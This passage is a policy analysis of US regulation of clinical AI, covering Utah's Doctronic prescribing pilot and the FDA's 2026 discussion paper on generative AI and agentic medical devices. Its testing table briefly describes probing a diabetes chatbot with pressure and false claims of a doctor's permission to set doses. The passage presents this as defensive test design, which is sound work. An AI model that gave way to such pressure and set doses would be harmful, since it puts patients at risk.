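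A second problem is that the federal drug statute allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. Utah has not licensed the software and has only promised not to punish its use, though the state's slides to the board list licensing as a long-term possibility. This hardly matters in the first phase, because a licensed doctor approves each prescription. Later, Doctronic could point to the doctor named on the prescription, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the statute if the doctor had never seen the request.

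In practice, the waiver may be enough for Doctronic to operate for now. Only the federal government can enforce the device statute, so neither the medical board nor a rival company can sue to make Doctronic seek clearance. If the FDA does nothing, Utah is the only regulator actively supervising the system.

Utah gets monthly reports and can stop the pilot immediately, which is closer supervision than most decision-support tools receive. But an FDA review would probably have required evidence about renewals before the launch. Utah instead accepted a study of urgent care and is collecting evidence about renewals from patients during the pilot.

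### More pilots in Utah, and different rules elsewhere

Before its agreement with Doctronic, Utah had approved ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Legion Health, which provides psychiatric care online, followed in spring 2026.

In October Utah added three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually run without human review. The state also brought in outside evaluators, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined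 the programme.

The acne pilot goes further than the others because Nolla Health's AI may write a patient's first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. A doctor has already diagnosed any patient seeking a renewal, but the AI must make the diagnosis for a first prescription. If it analyses photos of the patient's skin to do this, it could not use the decision-support exclusion either. Acne is a fairly safe condition to start with, although some acne drugs can cause severe birth defects. By the time of the slides, the state had about 40 more proposals to consider.

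Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have sandbox programmes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. State officials still have to approve each product, so having a sandbox law doesn't mean that a state will let AI prescribe.

Other states have restricted AI in clinical roles. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions in August 2025, though therapists may use it for administrative work. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or wording that imply a licensed professional is providing the care. California's rule mainly governs how companies present their software, so an AI that renewed prescriptions under its own name might comply with it and still break the state's ban on unlicensed practice.

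Congress could remove much of the federal uncertainty. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. Doctronic would still have to go to the FDA. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead let AI companies seek temporary waivers of federal rules, for up to ten years in total. Neither bill was known to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless they become law first.

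## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI and agents

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026, contains the agency's most detailed thinking on how to judge software that can discuss almost anything or act without a clinician. The FDA did not explain this when it cleared UpDoc after fairly conventional tests, or in the case of Doctronic, whose oversight it has so far left to Utah.

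In the 30-page paper, the FDA asks the public 26 questions. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA also leaves open whether current law would allow the ideas in it. Companies are therefore not required to follow the paper, and doing so gives them no legal protection.

Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and finished its main guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency set policy through decisions on individual products. It authorised the first change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress expressly allowed them. If the FDA does the same with LLMs, its decisions on the next few devices may matter more than the discussion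 paper.

The paper covers only products that are already medical devices. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as Innolitics quotes it. Covington notes that the agency didn't explain which LLM functions are devices. The paper gives little help to a company that wants to know whether its product is more like UpDoc or more like the decision support tools that the FDA leaves alone.

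### A grid for risk

The FDA would rate each function of a product on two scales. The first is about what the function does, and it has four main positions:

1. It gives information without directing anyone.
2. It gives information that directs someone to act.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts alone.

The second scale is about how much harm a wrong output could do to someone who relies on it. Risk rises along both scales.

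The FDA's examples show why it wants both. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency room visit, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software takes no action itself. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

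*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The comparison is useful but inexact, because the software's independence affects whether anyone catches a mistake, not how often the software makes one. A poor model with a tired supervisor could hurt more people than a good model working alone. The grid is therefore better for deciding how much evidence to demand than for predicting harm.

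Other factors can change a function's place on the grid. WSGR, a law firm, explains that the same output may be riskier if it goes to a patient rather than a professional, or to a generalist rather than a specialist. A measurement can be risky even if it doesn't tell anyone what to do, because the user may have no way to check it. For software that tells people how urgently they need care, the FDA is considering the risks of both overstating and understating the urgency. Sending everyone to the emergency room wastes resources, frightens people and eventually teaches them to ignore the advice. The Mount Sinai researchers found that ChatGPT Health made both kinds of mistake.

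### Three functions on the grid

The simplest case is a program that shows a doctor a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years. The program doesn't direct anyone's actions, the decision isn't urgent, and the doctor can compare the score with the patient's cholesterol and blood pressure. It therefore belongs at the informational end, although a badly wrong score could still matter over time.

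Doctronic's system would occupy several places on the grid. It acts under supervision while a doctor approves each renewal, but it would act alone in the pilot's last phase. The possible harm also depends on the drug, since an unsuitable renewal of a blood thinner is usually more dangerous than one of a statin. The FDA hasn't placed the system on the grid, and no rule requires anyone to do so.

A conversation is harder to classify because it can shift from general education toward advice about one patient's treatment. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for diabetes education. A patient of the Ohio clinic asks how long-acting insulin works and gets a textbook answer. The patient asks why morning readings might be high, and the chatbot lists several causes, including a dose that is too low. The patient then types in three high readings and a current dose of 20 units, and asks what people in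 that position usually do. The chatbot replies that they usually raise the dose by 2 units.

The patient will probably inject 22 units that evening, even though the chatbot never told them to. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. An answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words such as "should" or "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that.

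According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge such a product by how a conversation with it would realistically develop. The maker couldn't rely on a harmless first answer or on the word "education" in its marketing. It would have to stop the chatbot from discussing individual doses or produce the evidence the FDA expects of a dosing product. That seems right, because the danger to the patient is the same however the maker describes the product.

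The grid is not yet precise enough to use. WSGR stresses that the grid doesn't establish whether a product is a device or what evidence its maker needs. Covington says it is unclear how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. For example, UpDoc is only a class II device, but it gives patients insulin instructions, which the FDA places high on the grid.

### Ten things to test

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to testing generative AI, because nobody can test every sentence that a patient might type. The approach is similar to how examiners assess medical students, by testing a sample of their knowledge and skills, watching them practise, and inferring how they will treat other patients.

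The first part is benchmarking, running the product through standard tests without patients. The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it. A model's high score on a medical licensing exam would prove little about the product, because the maker's instructions, the documents the product searches and the screen design all affect what the patient reads.

The FDA proposes ten elements, and a maker would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk. The last column of the table below shows how a tester might apply each one to a diabetes chatbot.

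| Element | What the FDA wants to know | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Does it notice an emergency in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm? | The patient mentions vomiting during a chat about recipes |
| Staying within its purpose | Does it resist tricks, pressure and gradual drift, but still answer proper questions? | The patient insists that a doctor has allowed it to set doses |
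| Handling uncertainty | Does it admit doubt and defer to a clinician? | Two guidelines disagree |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know current guidelines, interactions and special groups of patients? | The patient is pregnant |
| Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions before settling on an answer? | The patient writes only "I feel shaky" |
| Calculation | Does it get doses and units right and question implausible values? | The patient enters 6.7, a normal reading in European units but not in American ones |
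| Communication | Can the patient understand it, and does it avoid pressure and over-reliance? | The patient reads poorly |
| Reliability | Does it answer consistently when the wording or order changes? | The tester asks the same question twenty ways |
| Performance across groups | Does it work equally well for different accents, dialects and populations? | The patient speaks with a strong regional accent |
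| Acting as an agent | Does it plan safely, notice tool errors and stop for a human when it should? | A glucose monitor sends yesterday's reading |

The maker would set the methods and pass marks before testing. The people grading the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model company. An LLM could do some of the grading, but it would also be expected to be independent. This is sensible because a grader built on the same model as the chatbot may make the same mistakes and mark wrong answers correct.

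The FDA didn't propose any pass marks. Lenz says makers normally derive these from a written account of what the device must do, and she objects that the FDA never discusses how to write one for a product with such varied outputs. In her view, this question arguably comes before the choice of tests. The objection is strong, because a company can measure accurately that its chatbot misses 2% of emergencies and still not know whether 2% is acceptable.

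### Trying the product in practice

The second part is clinical confirmation, which checks whether the product also works with real users or in realistic conditions. The FDA lists five kinds, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the product:

- **Retrospective evaluation:** the maker runs the product on information from past patients, with some artificial cases if real ones are scarce.
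- **Shadow deployment:** the product runs during real care, but its outputs stay hidden and don't affect anyone's treatment.
- **Standardised patients:** trained actors play patients, as they do in medical schools.
- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge how the product handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from it.
- **Prospective study:** patients or clinicians use the product while researchers follow the results, sometimes in a randomised trial.

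The FDA emphasises that not every device would need a prospective study. The cheaper methods suit some products much better than others. Shadow deployment works well for the thyroid tool in the Ohio clinic, because the tool can read a chart and produce a recommendation that nobody sees. It is poorly suited to a chatbot, because patients can't continue a conversation without seeing the chatbot's answers. Actors playing patients can hold a full conversation, but an actor who knows the script is likely to give clearer answers than a frightened patient.

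The maker also has to choose what to compare the product with. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". It adds that sometimes the maker should measure how the clinician and the software perform together, and it asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care patients would get without the device, which may be no care at all.

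That choice could decide whether a product passes. Suppose a chatbot recognises 85% of emergencies, a typical doctor recognises 90%, and patients on their own recognise 60%. The chatbot would fail a comparison with the doctor but still help a patient who has no doctor to ask. But it would make care worse for patients who used it instead of a doctor they already have, so the maker would need to show who uses it. Digital Health Insights also finds it unclear how a comparison with an average clinician would fit with legal liability. A court might not excuse a harmful answer just because the product is as good as the median doctor overall.

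### Where the comparison with doctors comes from

The FDA says clinicians' training and credentialing inspired its approach only "at a high level", but it cites academics who want to go further. In 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a framework in JAMA for licensing clinical AI. Lenz says the FDA's approach borrows from five stages of a medical career: training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

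Device review compares a product with the use its maker has stated. The argument for a licence is that this works for a program that measures tumours but works badly for a system that can respond to almost any medical complaint. A licence instead covers a field of work, and supervisors can widen it as the holder proves reliable.

Oscar Freyer and colleagues made a similar criticism about agents in Nature Medicine in 2025. They argued that device rules suit products that have a narrow purpose, change little after sale and work under human oversight. An agent can have a broad purpose, change often and take several steps before a person reviews them. They suggested that regulators start by using enforcement discretion and adapting existing rules. In the longer term, agents might gain autonomy in stages, as doctors in training do. Utah's three phases for Doctronic roughly follow this staged approach.

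The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a student who explains a rare disease correctly will also recognise a common emergency, because the two abilities usually go together in people. That assumption can fail for AI. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes but sent some patients with ketoacidosis home to wait. Every copy of a model also has the same blind spots, so they can harm patients wherever it is used, not just one doctor's patients. A model can also change after it is tested, so the earlier result may not apply to the new version.

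Software can be examined far more extensively than a medical student. A maker can put a chatbot through 50,000 conversations in a night, try every question twenty times and repeat the whole exam after each change. The comparison with exam candidates is helpful if the FDA uses it to justify far more testing than doctors get. It would be misleading if a pass led patients to trust the software as they would trust a doctor.

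### What the FDA asks of agents

Some agents would stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Hall Render gives care coordination, documentation and patient outreach as possible examples, so the Ohio clinic's referral agent may well be outside it too. An agent is more likely to be a device if it controls another device or takes a clinically significant action.

Suppose an agent adjusts a patient's insulin pump overnight. The FDA's tenth element has three main parts, and each would apply:

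- **Planning within limits:** the agent may raise the dose only within the range that the doctor has set, even if it concludes that a higher dose would work better.
- **Noticing tool errors:** if the glucose monitor returns exactly 142 for three hours, the agent should suspect a broken sensor and not a perfectly stable patient.
- **Human checkpoints:** the agent should stop for a person before it does something it can't undo.

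The last part is the hardest to apply. Insulin can't be removed once it is given, so every dose is irreversible, but an agent that woke the patient to approve each one would be useless. Pumps with fixed algorithms already make small adjustments without asking. A workable rule would let the agent make small adjustments alone and require approval for a large dose or for several small ones that add up to a large one. Manufacturers will need the FDA to define "irreversible", which it hasn't done.

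Testing each step separately would also overstate how reliably the agent completes the whole task. The referral in the Ohio clinic takes seven steps. If the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all seven right about 93% of the time (0.99⁷). The real figure could be higher if the agent catches its own mistakes, or lower if an early mistake causes later ones. A maker can measure it only by testing the complete task, including what happens when a tool fails halfway through.

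The FDA separately asks whether agents' autonomy, their use of outside tools and the reduced opportunity for human review justify extra oversight. It doesn't propose a separate set of rules for agents.

### Less certainty before sale, more checking afterwards

The most consequential idea in the paper is a trade. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring:

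- The maker repeats the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model.
- Independent clinicians review samples of real conversations.
- The maker watches for drift, a gradual loss of performance as the patients, the data or the model change.

There is a good case for this, because tests before launch cover only one version of the product and the situations testers thought of. Real patients will describe symptoms in ways nobody expected, and the model may change within months. A long study could also delay a good product until its model was obsolete.

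The objection is that the first patients bear the extra risk. Suppose patients have 100,000 conversations a month with a chatbot and one in 2,000 contains a dangerous answer. Clinicians who review 500 random conversations a month will take four months on average to find the first dangerous answer. By then the chatbot will have given about 200 dangerous answers.

Clinicians could improve on that by concentrating on conversations that mention doses or symptoms. The FDA also asks whether a supervisory AI agent could help, which could in principle read all 100,000 conversations. But someone would have to test the agent too, as the FDA recognises, and it might miss the same things as the chatbot.

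The trade therefore makes the most sense for products whose mistakes are visible and reversible. If an app gives poor advice on a mild rash, the patient will notice and try something else. If it tells a patient having a heart attack to go back to bed, monitoring may reveal the mistake, but too late to help that patient. The FDA could use its grid to decide where the trade is acceptable, although it hasn't said it will.

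The agency may also be less flexible than the paper suggests. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after a device goes on sale to settle some questions about its effectiveness, but in her firm's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to accept this.

### Changes and the confidential model file

The FDA's approach could help makers decide what to do when the model itself changes, which UpDoc's change control plan leaves open. The results of the tests before sale would become a baseline. The maker would repeat the tests after a change to the model, its instructions or the documents it searches, and compare the results with the baseline. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering several levels of control, from a note in the maker's own quality system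 to FDA authorisation before the change.

Hall Render sees a conflict between change control plans and generative AI, because nobody can fully specify the next model. A plan that specifies fixed tests instead of the model solves part of this problem, but not if the model company changes the model without telling anyone. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls.

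Makers often know little about the models they buy. The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, which would use an existing programme for confidential information from suppliers. The model company would describe the model to the FDA, and device makers could refer to the file with the company's permission. Hall Render lists the possible contents, which include:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
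- known limitations and ways it fails
- results on health benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

A file would save the FDA from examining the same model separately for every product. It wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

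The device maker might not learn much from the file. Hall Render explains that FDA reviewers could use the information without the model company disclosing it to each maker. A chatbot's maker could therefore be responsible for a weakness that is known to the FDA and the model company but not to the maker. The FDA could reduce this problem by requiring a public summary of known failures, and a maker could ask for the same information in its contract.

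Model companies might not take part. The FDA recognises their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Health care is a small part of a large AI company's business, and a file could expose weaknesses to a regulator that otherwise has no power over the company. Customer demand is probably the strongest incentive, because device makers will prefer a supplier with a file if it gets them through review faster.

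### More than 500 comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions with widely varied advice, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the commenters.

**Device makers and model developers** want flexibility, judging by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The letter from the Chamber, a business federation, draws on the views of both groups and some health systems. The Chamber supports using the grid to decide how much evidence a maker needs, but it does not want the grid to become a new set of device classes or to automatically determine a product's route to market.

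The Chamber also asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It argues that without them, makers could describe similar products differently and reviewers would have no common standard. It also fears that sharp lines between the cells would encourage companies to design products with the lines in mind instead of the actual risk. Both points are fair, and Rule 11 in Europe already gives chatbot makers this incentive.

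The Chamber is less convincing when it objects to the word "competency". It thinks the word implies human-like general ability and prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information, identifying treatments and recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. Those tasks are very close to the FDA's elements, and much of the disagreement is therefore about the name. The Chamber also argues that a function isn't riskier just because a patient uses it. That is true of general information to use at a later appointment, but a patient who gets an instruction to act on immediately usually has nobody to check it.

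Earlier consultations suggest that device makers may like lighter review before sale more than the monitoring. In comments on a previous FDA request about AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring, MedTech Dive reported. It preferred to rely on existing quality rules. AdvaMed has also warned that outside laboratories could duplicate the FDA's work and misjudge products, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. The new paper again raises the possibility of using outside testers.

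**Hospitals and clinicians** are more concerned about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the groups believe those companies are best able to evaluate their own tools. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

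The providers are right that a two-doctor clinic can't test a foundation model. But some failures start with the user. A hospital decides who gets access, which records the software can read and how much time staff have to check its drafts. In Annie's case, a reviewer noticed the false diagnoses and saved them anyway. A developer can make that mistake less likely, but it can't be responsible for how a practice organises its work.

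Patients have a particular stake in the proposed trade because they would use the products while the remaining uncertainty was highest. The FDA could ask makers to tell early users that a device reached the market with less evidence than usual. A person choosing between a chatbot and a long wait for a doctor might reasonably accept that risk, but only if they knew about it.

The FDA had taken no further publicly known step on the paper by early December 2026. An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive in the autumn that the FDA intended to use the feedback to inform future guidance. That guidance could take years if it follows the pattern of 2019.

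### Whether the FDA has the power

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and worry about confusion among regulators. States license doctors, and a federal exam for software that diagnoses and prescribes seems similar to a licence.

The doubt is weaker for the tests before sale. Lenz thinks these fit within the FDA's existing processes and notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. Checking whether a chatbot recognises a heart attack is a product test whatever the FDA calls it, and the FDA could avoid some of the legal argument by giving such tests a less medical name.

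Lenz is less sure about monitoring, which may need new powers. The FDA can already require surveillance after sale for certain class II devices. For devices that need premarket approval, Congress told the agency in 1997 to consider whether controls after sale could reduce the evidence of effectiveness it needs beforehand. But the FDA still has to clear or approve such devices before sale, so it can't leave all the evidence until afterwards.

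The FDA ran into this limit with precertification, a programme it tested from 2017 to 2022. Precertification would have given trusted software companies a lighter review before sale in return for monitoring afterwards, but the agency concluded that the programme would need new legislation. The trade in the 2026 paper applies to individual devices rather than whole companies, so it may require less legislation. A version that let the FDA order a maker to keep monitoring a device for years, and withdraw it if the results got worse, would be much safer legally if a law clearly authorised it.

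### Whether benchmarks can stand in for open-ended use

Benchmarks are useful because they are large, cheap and repeatable. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes choosing an evaluation method as a balance between rigour, practicality and scale, and treats benchmarks and human judgement as separate classes of evaluation. At the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI, Dr. Badano named evaluation by other models as a third class.

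Published tests have a particular weakness with LLMs because the questions may have been in the model's training data, so the model may reproduce an answer that it couldn't work out. Older tests also become so easy that they no longer separate good products from bad ones, and their cases may not resemble real patients. The FDA recognises all three problems. It asks whether independent organisations could hold secret sets of questions, which would deal with the first problem.

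Keeping the questions secret wouldn't solve the deeper problem that someone still has to think of them. OpenAI had tested its model before launching ChatGPT Health, and the Mount Sinai researchers still found dangerous failures, partly by playing down the symptoms in a case. Once someone has thought of that variation, a maker can add it to a benchmark and keep testing for it with little effort, but the next unexpected variation will again come from a patient or a curious researcher.

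Benchmarks are therefore much better at showing that a product is unfit than that it is fit. A chatbot that fails to recognise ketoacidosis in a written case shouldn't reach patients, even without a prospective study. Passing every test justifies only a closely supervised trial with real users. The FDA's approach allows for this because it combines benchmarks with clinical confirmation and monitoring. But it would stop working if the agency accepted a weak form of all three for the same product. A maker could then run a public benchmark, review some old records and promise to monitor, without anyone having watched a patient use the chatbot.

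### Who answers for an agent with several makers

The FDA considers the company seeking permission to sell the finished device responsible for all of it. The seller of the agent that adjusts an insulin pump, for example, may use a model from one company, a glucose monitor from another and a pump from a third. If an update to the model makes the agent rely on readings from a broken sensor, the seller has to find and correct the problem.

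This rule is clear and mostly fair, since the seller chose the parts and decided how they work together. It also gives the seller a reason to test the whole system after each update and to demand notice of updates, though a small company may not get that notice. The rule doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient, which is mainly up to state courts in the United States. The EU's new liability directive is more explicit because it also covers the LLM's supplier.

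The rule works less well if nobody sells the finished agent. A hospital could buy a general-purpose agent and link it to the record system, a cleared dosing program and the pumps on a ward. Each supplier could truthfully say that it sold one part for a different purpose. The hospital has arguably made a new device, but it could try to claim the Ohio clinic's exemption for home-made devices. The FDA would then have no application in which to ask for benchmarks, clinical confirmation or a monitoring plan.
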